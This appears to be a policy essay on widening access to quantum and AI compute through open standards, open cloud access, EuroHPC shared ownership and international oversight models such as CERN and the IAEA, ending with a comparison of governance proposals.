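A government worried about concentrated compute can try to break up the companies that hold it, or it can help more people use it. People who favour the second approach usually want both open access and open standards. Open access means that anyone with a reasonable purpose can use a machine, whatever their employer or country. An open standard is a published specification that any company may build to. Either can exist without the other. IBM publishes the language its quantum computers read but charges most users for time on them, and a public laboratory could give away time on a machine that works only with its manufacturer's software.

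### What wide access has produced so far

The argument for open access is strongest when nobody knows what a machine will be useful for, which is roughly true of quantum computers outside chemistry and code-breaking. A committee that rations machine time by expected value has to predict which uses will matter, and it will tend to pick familiar ones. Lane and Vermaas (2025), in *Exploring fair access to quantum computing*, warn that drug discovery gets heavy investment because pharmaceutical companies expect to profit from it, while climate modelling and water shortage forecasting get little.

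Outsiders also need access to check manufacturers' claims about their machines. Peltonen, Stirbu and Mikkonen could run the same circuits on four quantum computers from three manufacturers because Amazon Braket sells time on all of them (*Realization Divergence in Multi-Provider Quantum Computing*, 2026).

IBM has offered quantum processors over the cloud since 2016. Its programme of free processor time for researchers has provided more than 30,000 hours and supported over 160 peer-reviewed papers, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *IBM Quantum Credits*. But IBM accepts applications only from leading researchers with tenure-track or permanent posts, and looks for projects that can show progress in five to ten hours of processor time. The free plan gives ten minutes a month, so a user would need two and a half years to accumulate five hours. The papers are therefore good evidence for sharing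 machines among scientists, but weaker evidence for opening them to everyone.

The Open Quantum platform comes closer to giving everyone access. It offers free or cheap time on six machines from four manufacturers to users who agree to share their execution data. *Open Quantum Insights* (2026), a report by the platform's operator, Quantum Rings, covers September to November 2026. Users came from 59 countries, and 61% registered as individuals rather than as students or companies. Of the circuits the platform's software recognised, 63% tested the hardware and 20% were applications. The median circuit on real hardware used four qubits, few enough for a laptop to simulate instantly.

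These figures suggest that wide access is already training people but has not yet revealed many applications. Nearly a third of the circuits matched no textbook algorithm. Some of those may be new ideas, but beginners' mistakes would look much the same. AI agents also submitted at least a fifth of the jobs, so growth in traffic overstates growth in the number of trained people.

### Languages for quantum programs

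A common programming language reduces lock-in, because users can take their programs to another provider. The best known is OpenQASM, which IBM developed. Amazon adopted version 3 for its Braket service in 2022 and took a seat on the committee that steers the language, as AWS's *Amazon Braket adds support for OpenQASM 3.0* (2022) explains. A complete program can be very short:

```
OPENQASM 3;
qubit[2] q;
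bit[2] c;
h q[0];
cnot q[0], q[1];
c = measure q;
```

The `h` gate puts the first qubit into an equal superposition of 0 and 1. The `cnot` gate then flips the second qubit if the first is 1, which entangles them. A perfect machine returns 00 half the time and 11 the other half. Physicists call this a Bell circuit and often use it as a first test of new hardware.

OpenQASM 3 added loops, branches and control over timing. Error correction needs branches because the next step depends on the result of measuring the check qubits. But few tools accept the whole language, so two providers can both support OpenQASM 3 and still reject some of each other's programs. IBM's *OpenQASM 3 feature table* shows that even the company's own programming kit, Qiskit, cannot read files that declare variables.

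Compilers, the programs that translate a user's code for a machine, need a common format too. Connecting ten languages to ten kinds of machine would take 100 translators if programmers wrote one for every pair, but only 20 with a shared format in the middle. Microsoft and the QIR Alliance introduced the Quantum Intermediate Representation (QIR) for this purpose in 2020–2021. It extends LLVM, a framework that compilers for many ordinary programming languages already use.

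Quantum machines differ in what they can do, so QIR comes in several "profiles". Microsoft's *QIR target profile types in Azure Quantum* lists IonQ's and Rigetti's machines under the Base profile, in which a program can't use a measurement result to decide what to do next. Quantinuum's machines accept the Adaptive profile, which allows this within limits. A program written for IonQ's machines should therefore run on Quantinuum's, but one that uses the extra abilities of Quantinuum's machines can't run on IonQ's. Quantinuum says that even the fuller version of the Adaptive profile doesn't cover everything its own language, Guppy, can express.

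Researchers disagree about how widely QIR has spread. *Tackling the Challenges of Adding Pulse-level Support to a Heterogeneous HPCQC Software* (2025) describes it as a universal exchange language that many toolchains already use. *Integrating Quantum Software Tools with(in) MLIR* (2026) finds that QIR has emerged slowly and that the many tools still lack a unified way to connect. Both may be right, since a tool can support QIR without supporting the parts that another tool needs.

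### One program on two machines

A student who runs the Bell circuit on IQM's Emerald through Amazon Braket can switch to Rigetti's Cepheus by changing the line that names the device and resubmitting the job. The rest of her program, her account and her billing stay the same. Peltonen and colleagues found that at this level all four of their machines accepted the circuit's two gates unchanged.

The differences begin one level down, where the compiler translates the program into native gates, the operations that a device physically performs. For Emerald it produced seven gates (six single-qubit rotations and one two-qubit gate). For Cepheus it produced eight, with a different kind of two-qubit gate. The common compiler needed a plug-in from IonQ to produce native gates for IonQ's Forte-1. The student can ignore these differences unless she wants to control exactly what the hardware does, perhaps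 to test a way of reducing errors. Then she has to write in native gates and rewrite the program for every machine.

Larger programs pay a higher price for moving. On most superconducting chips a two-qubit gate works only between neighbouring qubits. If a program needs a gate between two distant ones, the compiler first moves their states closer with swaps, each of which typically costs three extra two-qubit gates. Domingo, Tarpanov and colleagues (2026), in *eigenkit*, measured this cost with a software library that sends one program to different providers when the user changes a setting. They compared Emerald, whose 54 qubits form a square grid, with IBM's Heron, whose 156 qubits form a sparser pattern of hexagons. They wrote one family of circuits to suit each chip and counted the two-qubit gates after compiling:

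| Circuit | On IQM Emerald | On IBM Heron |
|---|---|---|
| 20 qubits, hexagon pattern | 38 | 38 |
| 20 qubits, grid pattern | 60 | 107 |
| 54 qubits, hexagon pattern | 206 | 118 |
| 54 qubits, grid pattern | 170 | 427 |

If one two-qubit gate in a thousand fails, a circuit with 170 of these gates finishes without an error about 84% of the time, and one with 427 about 65%. In the actual runs of the largest grid circuit, Emerald preserved about 85% of the ideal signal and Heron about 76%. Domingo and colleagues ran each circuit only once on each machine, so the results don't establish which device is better, but the gate counts alone show that the mismatch adds substantial overhead in both directions.

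A customer with a portable program can therefore switch chips without rewriting it, but may still lose accuracy on a chip that suits it less well. AI may soon make the rewriting easy even without a standard. *Autonomous Code Migration for Quantum Programming Languages* (2026) studied AI agents moving benchmark programs between IBM's Qiskit and NVIDIA's CUDA-Q. Mismatches between the two systems, such as how they handle a measurement partway through a program, mattered more than the program's length. Programs that could reuse an earlier solution generally took less effort. If agents keep improving at this, hardware differences will be the main thing that still ties customers to a vendor.

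### Benchmarks and the ISO/IEC committee

A customer who can switch machines still needs to know which one is better. One common benchmark, quantum volume, uses random circuits with as many layers as qubits. If the largest circuit a machine can run reliably has *n* qubits, its score is 2^*n*. Other benchmarks measure speed or performance on sample applications.

Benchmark results can depend on choices that a buyer never sees. Peltonen and colleagues ran a textbook algorithm at several sizes, using a fixed rule to choose the physical qubits. The 8-qubit version strayed further from the correct answer than the 12-qubit version on IQM's Emerald, but the reverse was true on IQM's Garnet, which has the same native gates. The team attributes such reversals mainly to where the circuit sits on the chip. A manufacturer could choose the placement that makes its machine look best, so an agreed benchmark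 would have to rule that out.

ISO/IEC JTC 3, a joint committee that the two main international standards bodies launched in January 2024, develops official standards for quantum technology. The British standards body, BSI, lists only one published standard in the committee's field, a vocabulary of quantum computing from May 2024, which costs about €116 as a PDF. The drafts that the committee discussed in November 2025 included two more vocabularies, a test method for gravity sensors and an introduction to quantum computing, according to ITnation's *Insights from the IEC/ISO JTC 3 Quantum Standardization Meeting* (2025). None of these drafts would help users move a program from one quantum computer to another.

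The committee's working group on the quantum computing supply chain had 76 members from 18 countries by July 2026. In *The Global Quantum Standards Landscape in 2026*, Lin (2026), who chairs the American delegation's national committee, still listed getting industry to take part as a challenge. Germanò's fear that a few rich firms will settle the technical rules in closed meetings doesn't yet fit this committee well. The rules that affect users today come from IBM, Microsoft and the groups around them.

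### Open rivals to NVIDIA's links and software

In AI compute, openness mainly means reducing dependence on NVIDIA. Its customers rely on two products that other chip makers can't freely copy: NVLink, which connects the 72 GPUs in a rack, and CUDA, the software engineers have used since 2007 to program NVIDIA's chips.

UALink is an open alternative to NVLink. In April 2025, a consortium that includes AMD, Google, Meta and Microsoft published the first version, which can connect up to 1,024 chips in one group. A common specification lets a company that makes only switches sell them to several chip designers, and a new designer doesn't have to invent its own link. For connections between racks, the Ultra Ethernet specification, published in June 2025, adapts ordinary Ethernet to compete with InfiniBand, a faster type of network that NVIDIA acquired when it bought Mellanox in 2020. Neither standard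 lets a customer put an AMD chip into an NVIDIA rack.

Software is further along. Most researchers write their models in PyTorch, which Meta created and handed to the non-profit Linux Foundation in 2022. A PyTorch program can specify a matrix multiplication without naming a chip, so much the same code runs on hardware from NVIDIA, AMD or Google. Small programs called kernels carry out each operation, and engineers tune them to a chip's memory. Triton, which OpenAI released in 2021, lets an engineer write a kernel once and compile it for NVIDIA or AMD chips. AMD's open-source software, ROCm, includes a tool that converts code written for NVIDIA's CUDA platform.

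The remaining drawback of portable code is speed. If a portable kernel runs 10% slower than a hand-tuned one, a developer with 50,000 GPUs loses the equivalent of 5,000 of them. A large developer will therefore keep paying engineers to tune its code for each chip, as Anthropic does for chips from NVIDIA, Google and Amazon. A smaller company gains more from a common software layer because it can't afford a separate team for each chip.

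### How NIST chose post-quantum cryptography in public

Governments have often set cryptographic standards with help from their intelligence agencies, and the results have not always been trustworthy. In 2006 NIST approved a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had promoted. A year later two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever picked its constants could have kept a secret key for predicting its output. NIST withdrew it in 2014, after leaked documents strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had kept such a key.

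NIST ran an open competition to choose standards for post-quantum cryptography. In December 2016 it invited anyone in the world to submit a design. It received 82 submissions, accepted 69 as complete, then published those and encouraged cryptographers to break them. It cut the field to 26 in January 2019 and to 15 in July 2020, chose four algorithms in July 2022, and issued the first three finished standards in August 2024.

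The public attacks were the most useful part of NIST's competition. In February 2022 Ward Beullens, a researcher at IBM, showed how to break Rainbow, a finalist for digital signatures, in a weekend on a laptop. That July, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven broke SIKE, a method for agreeing on keys, in about an hour on a single processor core, only weeks after NIST had kept it in the competition for further study. A government that had picked Rainbow or SIKE in private might have relied on it for years.

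The competition took nearly eight years, and its openness had limits. Outsiders supplied designs and attacks, but NIST's staff made the final choices, with advice from the NSA. Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer who had worked on competing designs, sued in 2022 to obtain records of NIST's dealings with the NSA.

Published ciphers support the case for open standards more than the case for open access. A cipher has to resist attackers who know how it works, since they can study any software that uses it, so publishing the design gives them little extra help. Time on a quantum processor, however, gives users an ability they didn't have, as do detailed attack methods. Some researchers now withhold the circuits they design for breaking encryption.

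### What the builders of a European machine think

OpenSuperQPlus is a European project to build a large quantum computer from superconducting qubits. Lane and Vermaas, who work on the ethics of technology at TU Delft, surveyed its researchers about who should get to use the computer. Over 60% gave top priority to quantum computing research and development or to fundamental quantum physics, and 90% thought a project's potential contribution to science was important or extremely important. Only 8% thought the public had a legitimate claim to access. Respondents mostly cited the scarcity of machine time and the work of supporting more users.

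Respondents also favoured Europeans. More than 95% considered the machine's potential to promote public goods inside the EU important or extremely important, but over half saw little relevance in its potential to address global inequality or advance EU interests abroad. Half rated profitable use by EU companies and other EU users as important or extremely important, while half rated profitable use by non-EU users as completely irrelevant. Their usual reason was that European taxpayers had paid for the machine. More than 70% agreed that transparency mattered most in deciding who gets access.

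Lane and Vermaas don't report the number of respondents, the response rate, the recruitment method or the question wording. The 8% could be two people out of 25 or 20 out of 250. The respondents were also building the machine, and they ranked their own kind of work as its most important use. Teachers or small companies would probably answer differently. The survey is still informative about the people who will advise on the access rules, and they don't seem to want fully open access.

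Lane and Vermaas criticise these answers for assuming that if others benefit, Europe loses. That is true of machine time, because a school and a physicist can't both use the same hour, but not of what users learn. One respondent credited IBM's free access with creating "a vibrant community" of users, whose interest eventually helps the scientists too.

### The quantum divide

Countries without quantum technology may fall so far behind that they can't catch up, a worry known as the "quantum divide." The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *How Quantum Militarisation Is Creating a New Divide* reports that more than 150 countries have no national quantum strategy. It also cites a European Commission finding that China accounts for about 46% of quantum patent filings, the United States for 23% and the EU for 6%. Just Security's *The Digital Divide Meets the Quantum Divide* predicts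 a "triple disadvantage" for poorer countries: their encryption becomes vulnerable, their industries miss out on new products, and they come to depend on foreign suppliers for protection. It adds that export controls aimed at rivals such as China also shut out researchers in the Global South.

The encryption argument is the least convincing part of the case for open access. NIST publishes its post-quantum standards for free. A ministry in Ghana needs money and engineers to replace its old software, and finding them is a serious problem, but it doesn't need a quantum processor or anyone's permission.

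Export licences probably exclude fewer people than the argument implies. The American rule doesn't cover quantum computers with fewer than 34 qubits, BIS considers applications for most non-allied countries case by case, and ordinary cloud use generally needs no licence. Price and a shortage of trained people are likely to be bigger barriers. The worry about dependence is better founded, because a university that relies entirely on a foreign cloud for teaching and research can lose both if the provider or its government changes the rules.

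Just Security considers a "Qubits for Peace" bargain, modelled on President Eisenhower's 1953 Atoms for Peace proposal, in which advanced countries would share quantum technology with countries that promise not to use it militarily. It doubts the idea would work, because no country or coalition is now strong enough to dictate the terms and because civilian and military uses of the technology are hard to tell apart.

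The Open Quantum Institute is a smaller attempt to narrow the divide. Companies donate time on their quantum computers, and the institute gives it to teams working on problems linked to the United Nations' development goals, with an emphasis on regions that have little quantum hardware. The Geneva foundation GESDA developed the idea, CERN has hosted the institute since March 2024, and the bank UBS supports it. The pilot phase runs to the end of 2026.

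The Open Quantum Institute helps teams develop an idea into a full proposal. Each team must then convince outside experts before it tests a small version on a simulator and later on a real machine. The institute had supported 19 such projects by September 2025. Its *From ideation to proof of concept* (2025) describes how 42 experts judged eight full proposals in May 2025. They advanced one, gave four teams more time and ended three. The successful team wants to predict the properties of molecules that could become antibiotics, and its next step was to run a test on a simulator.

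The institute also trains people. Yiannouli (2025), in *Bridging the Quantum Divide Beyond the International Year of Quantum*, counts more than 380 participants in that year's hackathons, and over 45 students attended Pakistan's first quantum hackathon in February 2026. This training is useful, but it reaches few people. The institute's page on cloud access doesn't give the number of hours companies have donated. Still, good problems seem to be scarcer than machine time, since only one proposal in eight advanced to a simulator.

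### Large firms, early mistakes and hostile users

Large companies often end up writing open standards, as critics point out. IBM started OpenQASM, Microsoft proposed QIR, and some of the world's richest companies lead UALink. But the companies behind UALink support it because they want cheaper alternatives to NVIDIA, and smaller chip designers can use the result. Outsiders can also defeat a well-connected proposal. In the post-quantum cryptography competition, two academics eliminated SIKE, whose team included researchers from Microsoft and Amazon, by showing how to break it. That was decisive because a cipher that can be broken is unsafe no matter who supports it. A dispute about how a chip should report its errors has no such test, so the company that sends the most engineers to meetings has a better chance of winning.

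A standard adopted too early can also preserve a poor design. OpenQASM 2 could describe any quantum computation, but it lacked features that error correction needs, and its developers had to extend it. *HUGR* (2025) similarly criticizes QIR for not letting programmers add their own higher-level building blocks. The paper presents a competing format, which Quantinuum's newest compiler uses, so the criticism comes from an interested party. Other engineers have added pulse-level control to QIR through its existing extension points. Mistakes in a software format are fairly easy to correct while few people depend on it. A bad standard for physical links would be harder to correct, because companies build it into chips and switches that stay in service for years. NIST reduced the risk in cryptography by choosing algorithms that rest on different mathematics, and in March 2025 it picked another,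 HQC, as a backup.

The most serious objection is that openness also helps hostile users. An open standard can help them even though it gives no one time on a machine. If a Chinese laboratory writes its models in PyTorch, it can move more easily from NVIDIA's chips to Huawei's, and Huawei supplies a plug-in for this. Such portability makes sanctioned customers less dependent on the United States, which weakens the threat behind an export control. Supporters of openness should accept that this is a real drawback. But PyTorch has been public for years, so a government can't withdraw it, and closing future versions would hurt every other user more.

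Open access to the machines needs more caution than open standards, because a provider can still refuse a particular user. *The Nexus of Quantum Technology, Intellectual Property, and National Security* (Kop, 2026) proposes "security-sufficient openness" as a middle position. Under this approach, a restriction should provide enough security, restrict trade as little as possible and leave room for innovation, with denial as the default only in a few especially sensitive areas. This divides the burden of proof sensibly. Students running four-qubit circuits would easily get access, but a customer who wanted a future code-breaking machine would not. The cases in between are harder and depend on how soon a quantum processor becomes dangerous and whether its operator could recognise a dangerous job.

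## The case for shared ownership and international oversight

The owner of a quantum computer decides who may use it, even when open standards make it easier to move programs between machines. Some governments and scholars therefore want several states to own or supervise the most important hardware together. States can buy a computer jointly and divide its time, as European countries do through the supercomputing body EuroHPC. They can pool their money and scientists in one laboratory, as European countries did at CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva. Or each state can keep its own machines and let international inspectors check them, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks nuclear material. Inspections can reassure states about what their rivals are doing, but they don't give anyone machine time.

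### Who pays for Europe's quantum computers, and who may use them

EuroHPC (the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking) gets 45% of its money from the EU, 45% from participating states and 10% from private members, according to Lane and colleagues. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) raised the EU's maximum contribution from about €3.1 billion to €4.1 billion, which participating states must at least match. It also made quantum technology a formal part of EuroHPC's work. The regulation took effect on 20 January 2026 (EuroHPC JU, 2026).

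EuroHPC is the sole owner of the quantum computers it buys, and a national institution hosts and runs each one. Under the 2021 regulation, the EU receives time on a machine in proportion to what it paid, up to half of the total. The states that paid the rest divide the remaining time.

A chemist at a Spanish university can apply for free computing time from the EU's share. Independent experts judge most proposals, and she must publish her results. A small company can also get free time to develop a product, without having to publish. A larger company gets free time for work under an EU research grant, but otherwise pays the market price. Paying customers skip peer review. According to Lane and colleagues, such commercial use is limited to 20% of the EU's share.

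The 20% cap on paid use applies only to the EU's share of a machine's time, which is at most half. Paid use of that share can therefore take up no more than 10% of the machine's total time, or 2.4 hours a day if it runs around the clock. The host and its partners decide how much of their own share to sell, so the cap limits commercial use less than it appears to.

The EU's half is also open to people outside the EU in countries that have joined certain EU research and digital programmes, such as Norway and Britain. Others need an exception, which EuroHPC can make for international cooperation on reciprocal terms or where the EU benefits. The machines are mainly for civilian work, although this includes cybersecurity research with military uses. The EU can also claim time for needs it considers essential to its security and defence. EuroHPC prevents any one company or government from controlling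 a machine, but access goes mostly to those who paid for it and their partners.

The European Commission also planned to propose a Quantum Act in 2026. In *A Strategic Framework for the European Quantum Act*, Kop and Forrest want it to start from technical standards. Both the European Parliament and the member states must approve any proposal, which usually takes more than a year. As of December 2026, EuroHPC's rules are still the EU's binding rules for sharing quantum computers.

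### A smaller public share in the AI gigafactories

The January 2026 amendment also created "AI gigafactories", sites large enough to train and run very large models. Public ownership is much weaker here. The EU pays up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing equipment, and one or more states must at least match it. A consortium, usually with private partners, covers the rest and all the running costs. If the EU and the states each pay 17%, the consortium pays 66% of the capital cost and keeps about two thirds of the computing time. The article on gigafactories sets no percentage cap on commercial use.

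The public funders instead get a veto over some decisions. A body of the Commission and the paying states must approve any access agreement with a foreign organisation that might threaten the EU's security or autonomy. It must also approve changing the ultimate ownership or moving critical equipment out of the EU. This is a good bargain for the public side, which gets more control than its share of the money would normally buy. The American government's stakes in quantum companies, by contrast, are non-controlling.

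The EU can hold a competition to choose projects that build open frontier models and give them some of its computing time for free. This would help European laboratories that can't afford a large cluster, provided the sites are big enough to be useful. The Commission has described a gigafactory as having around 100,000 advanced chips, and Digital Watch's *EU advances ambitious gigafactory programme for AI leadership* forecasts up to five sites. A site with 100,000 Rubin GPUs would have the computing power of nearly 900,000 H100s, well below Colossus 2 today. Five such sites would have the power of about 4.4 million H100s, somewhat less than Google alone owned at the end of 2025.

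Joint ownership doesn't remove the dependence on American chips either. The amendment lets EuroHPC negotiate contracts for advanced processors on behalf of all the gigafactories, which should help with price and delivery. But a gigafactory operator that wanted to rent 86 Rubin GPUs to a Chinese company would need an American licence under the November 2026 rule, even if every European owner approved.

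### How SURF might divide a 16-qubit machine

Lane and colleagues worked through the allocation problem for one EuroHPC machine, the 16-qubit computer that the Dutch cooperative SURF is to host. They begin with the philosopher John Broome's idea that a fair division satisfies people's claims in proportion to their strength. To establish who has a claim and how strong it is, they propose six steps:

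1. List the laws, contracts and policies that already restrict access.
2. Work out what the host is still free to decide.
3. Write down the host's own values.
4. Find the choices on which those values conflict.
5. Discuss these conflicts with users and other people affected.
6. Turn the results into recommendations, and take any unresolved conflict back to step 3.

EuroHPC's rules determine who can use the EU's half of the machine's time. SURF and its Dutch, Belgian and French partners can decide who uses their own half, although Lane and colleagues advise them not to admit more outsiders than EuroHPC does. SURF had already adopted autonomy, justice and humanity as values for its digital work. Justice and humanity favour open science and access for foreign researchers, but autonomy can mean making Europe technologically self-reliant. The values also give conflicting guidance on whether to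 prioritise the best scientists or train new ones, and on whether to publish who uses the machine or protect users' privacy.

On 6 February 2025, the team presented these conflicts at a workshop with participants from SURF, Dutch and Belgian research institutions, a Dutch government inspectorate and a centre that studies quantum technology and society. Many thought working with foreigners could strengthen the region. They suggested calling for proposals on problems that matter locally and giving computer time to outsiders who publish reusable results or build lasting exchanges with local institutions. Foreign users would also have to credit SURF and its partners. These conditions are sensible, but they require foreign users to offer something in return for access, much as the researchers in the OpenSuperQPlus survey preferred. A scientist from a poor country with little to offer would still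 struggle to get time.

To handle the conflict between developing talent and rewarding scientific excellence, the workshop proposed that SURF first use the machine mainly for training and for learning what the hardware can do, then give more weight to scientific merit as people gained experience. Older equipment could go to the public while leading researchers used the newest. Most of the discussion favoured selling time commercially only as far as the income helped users who couldn't pay, but some participants wanted the highest possible return.

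Nobody found a good way to enforce the rules. If SURF gave priority to companies doing research and development, a company could relabel ordinary product work as research. SURF might also have trouble checking what a program was for, and participants thought it too paternalistic to make users submit their code for review. One suggestion was to ask users for a detailed plan instead, which would at least make misuse more work. Another was to have experts judge whether a project needs a quantum computer at all. Lane and colleagues regard the plan as a way of coping with the problem and the expert panel as a partial solution.

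Weak enforcement matters little for security on this machine. A full description of 16 qubits takes 65,536 amplitudes, about a megabyte of data, so anyone who wanted to misuse the machine could simulate it on a phone. Its harm would be unfairness to honest applicants. Enforcement could matter more later, because SURF plans to expand the computer after two years and hosts of much larger machines may copy its rules. The workshop was small and involved mostly Dutch and Belgian institutions, so it can't show what other users would accept. The study also left out the separate priorities of SURF's partners.

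### Public AI compute outside EuroHPC

Governments also provide AI compute without sharing ownership across borders. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) compares such programmes, drawing on interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts. Some governments run large general-purpose supercomputers, as the US Department of Energy does. Britain's AI Research Resource and the US National AI Research Resource focus on AI. India's Open Cloud Compute and China's city-owned data centres spread compute across many smaller sites. India also gives users vouchers for time on commercial clouds.

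Vouchers are the quickest to introduce because they don't require a new building, but the money goes to existing providers and may strengthen them. A public data centre only partly avoids this, because the government still has to buy the chips. Davies and Vipra recommend keeping industry lobbyists away from compute strategy, attaching conditions to access and combining public compute with other measures against concentration. They also found that most programmes serve researchers rather than wider public uses.

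The sums are small compared with private spending. If the EU and the participating states each paid the €4.1 billion, their combined contribution to EuroHPC for 2021–2027 would be about 1% of what the world now spends on AI chips and data centres in a single year. That money could pay for a lot of university research and perhaps some open models, but it would leave most AI compute with the same companies.

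### Why CERN worked

Twelve European states signed CERN's founding convention in 1953. They lacked a large particle accelerator, which most could not afford to build alone, and their physicists were leaving for better-equipped American laboratories. Members pay roughly in proportion to national income, and each has one vote on the governing council. The convention bans work for military requirements and requires CERN to publish its results or make them generally available. Verification was hardly an issue, because scientists from all the member states worked at the same site and had no secret product to divert. The states could also agree more easily because particle physics offered no immediate profit or weapon.

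Quantum computing has some of these features. The machines are expensive, useful ones are still some way off and progress depends on physicists from many countries. Kop (2025), in *Towards an Atomic Agency for Quantum-AI*, proposes international research centres modelled on CERN or on ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in France, and argues that fault-tolerant quantum computers require expertise from around the world. But companies already sell quantum computing, and governments restrict exports of the hardware. A joint quantum laboratory would also have to choose one design before anyone knows which is best, whereas CERN's members could agree on which accelerator to build. EuroHPC has avoided that choice by putting different types of machine in different countries.

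ITER, the international fusion project, shows how slow shared ownership can be. China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the agreement in 2006 and expected the reactor to start in 2016. In 2024 the project moved the start of research to 2034, an 18-year delay that would make a quantum computer obsolete. Each member makes parts at home, which spreads the contracts and the know-how but makes assembly very hard to coordinate.

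The comparison with CERN is weakest for AI compute. Companies are already building the largest clusters for profit, so a joint laboratory would have to bid against them for chips and engineers. It might still do work that companies neglect, such as safety research whose results everyone can use.

A joint laboratory also depends on its members staying on good terms. CERN ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in November 2024 over the war in Ukraine.

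### What nuclear inspectors can check

The IAEA was founded in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave it a much larger role. Most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and agreed to inspections. In return, the nuclear-armed states promised to pursue disarmament and share civilian nuclear technology, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) summarises the bargain. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies, but both preferred a world with fewer nuclear powers.

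Highly enriched uranium and plutonium were scarce because making them takes large, specialised plants. They can also be measured. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. Its inspectors weigh material, seal containers, install cameras and test dust for traces of enrichment.

If the inspectors find a breach, they report it to a board of 35 countries, which can refer the case to the UN Security Council. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), the IAEA itself cannot impose sanctions or use force, which is left to the Security Council and its members. North Korea showed how little this system may achieve. It refused a special inspection in 1993, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, after which the IAEA gained wider inspection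 rights through a new agreement, the Additional Protocol. The protocol is voluntary, so the most worrying states can decline the most intrusive inspections, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out.

Still, the system has probably done a lot of good. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. Alliances and American pressure also deserve much of the credit. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that inspections at first covered only research reactors and small power reactors, then expanded over time. An AI agency could begin in the same way.

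*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* objects that inspectors can count centrifuges but have no equivalent for AI capabilities. The objection is right about capabilities but weaker for compute, because inspectors could count the chips at a data centre and compare their serial numbers with factory records. The count would show how much computing a site could do, but not what the computing was used for. It would also become a worse measure of danger every year as algorithms improve, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little.

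A quantum computer would be easy to inspect if its owner declared it. Inspectors could count the qubits and run test circuits to measure the error rates. An undeclared machine would be much harder to find, since it could sit in an ordinary laboratory and wouldn't leave radioactive dust as nuclear work can.

The incentives are different too. Before the treaty, countries had few good ways to protect themselves from a neighbour's bomb, but they can protect future messages from a neighbour's quantum computer with post-quantum cryptography, which requires no treaty or foreign inspections. A bargain is easier to imagine for AI compute, because countries without chip factories could accept inspections in return for chips. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule offered a similar bargain by letting companies obtain more chips if they met American security conditions. An international agency might get wider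 acceptance for such conditions, but the United States would have to give up deciding alone who qualifies.

An inspectorate also needs an agreed rule to enforce. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that separate treaties created the IAEA, the ban on spreading nuclear weapons and the later limits on American and Soviet arsenals. States do not yet agree on which AI systems or quantum computers they would prohibit.

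### Four proposals and what each would do about a breach

The best-known proposals differ greatly in strength. Kop proposed the agency for quantum and AI in his 2025 paper and the "LSI test" in his later work on quantum controls. He also wrote the G7 plan for CIGI, a Canadian think tank. Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed the Compute Pause Button to stop dangerous training runs.

| Proposal | Who would join | What inspectors would check | After a breach |
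|---|---|---|---|
| Agency for quantum and AI | States that sign a UN treaty, with duties that depend on their capabilities | States' declarations and, where agreed, sites | A report to treaty members and the UN |
| LSI test | The United States and its allies | Nothing; governments assess their own restrictions | No set penalty |
| G7 quantum plan | The seven G7 countries | Nothing; members report on progress | No set penalty |
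| Compute Pause Button | Major chip-producing states or members of a wider treaty | Chip factories, suppliers, data centres and cloud records | Fines, lost licences, seized chips and sanctions |

Kop's agency would follow the nuclear model closely. A treaty would ban the spread of listed high-risk quantum capabilities, protect the right to peaceful research and give compliant states easier access to non-sensitive technology. The agency would have a board, a technical staff and its own inspectors. Kop acknowledges several difficulties. Negotiators would have to define a "weaponizable" quantum technology even though the same software and machines have civilian uses. Inspectors would need access to laboratories full of state and commercial secrets. Broad restrictions could hold back useful research. These objections seem strong enough to rule out a full agency for now. Kop also sketches a slower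 route through existing bodies, a non-binding UN declaration and measures to build trust.

The LSI test (short for "least trade-restrictive, security-sufficient, innovation-preserving") is more modest. Kop uses it to put "security-sufficient openness" into practice, and in *Quantum Needs a Smarter Legal Control Plane* he reduces it to whether a government has picked the narrowest restriction that works. BIS's decision to require annual reports rather than licences for foreign quantum staff would probably pass. The test is less helpful when people disagree about how much security is sufficient. An official who expects a code-breaking machine in three years and a manufacturer who expects one in twenty years could both apply it to the 34-qubit threshold and reach opposite conclusions.

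The test also reflects a change in Kop's emphasis. In 2025 Kop wanted the United States and China to work together again on shared values, but by February 2026 was writing about a coalition of the United States and its allies that would deny sensitive quantum capabilities to adversaries. A coalition is easier to assemble than a global treaty, but it can't inspect its main rival.

Kop and Forrest (2026), in *Global Quantum Governance*, tried out existing rules on imagined breakthroughs, including quantum-assisted medical diagnosis and networks of linked quantum computers, and concluded that current governance may prove inadequate. Meneses and Myers, in *Quantum Governance*, describe the brief's remedy as an international framework based on standards. Kop (2026), in *Why Quantum Governance Needs More Than a Common Vision at Évian*, turned this general approach into five tasks for the G7:

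- common dates for moving to post-quantum cryptography
- a study of weak points in the supply chain
- a shared plan for technical standards
- guidance on export controls
- a report on market power.

Each task would have a deadline and a responsible institution, which would report to the G7's leaders in 2027. None of this needs a treaty. Kop objects that the G7's 2025 statement on quantum technology had no timetable, and says the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, already supplied the principles in May 2026. The plan could do some good quickly, particularly on cryptography, where every member benefits from acting even if the others are slow. It would do little for countries outside the G7.

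Al Ramiah and colleagues propose the most intrusive system. Each advanced chip would get a cryptographic identity at the factory, and a registry would record its owner, location and declared purpose. Factories would log every batch of silicon wafers so that inspectors could compare output with shipments, and governments could set production quotas. Data centres would face regular audits and surprise visits. A company that broke the rules could lose its production licence or its supply of parts.

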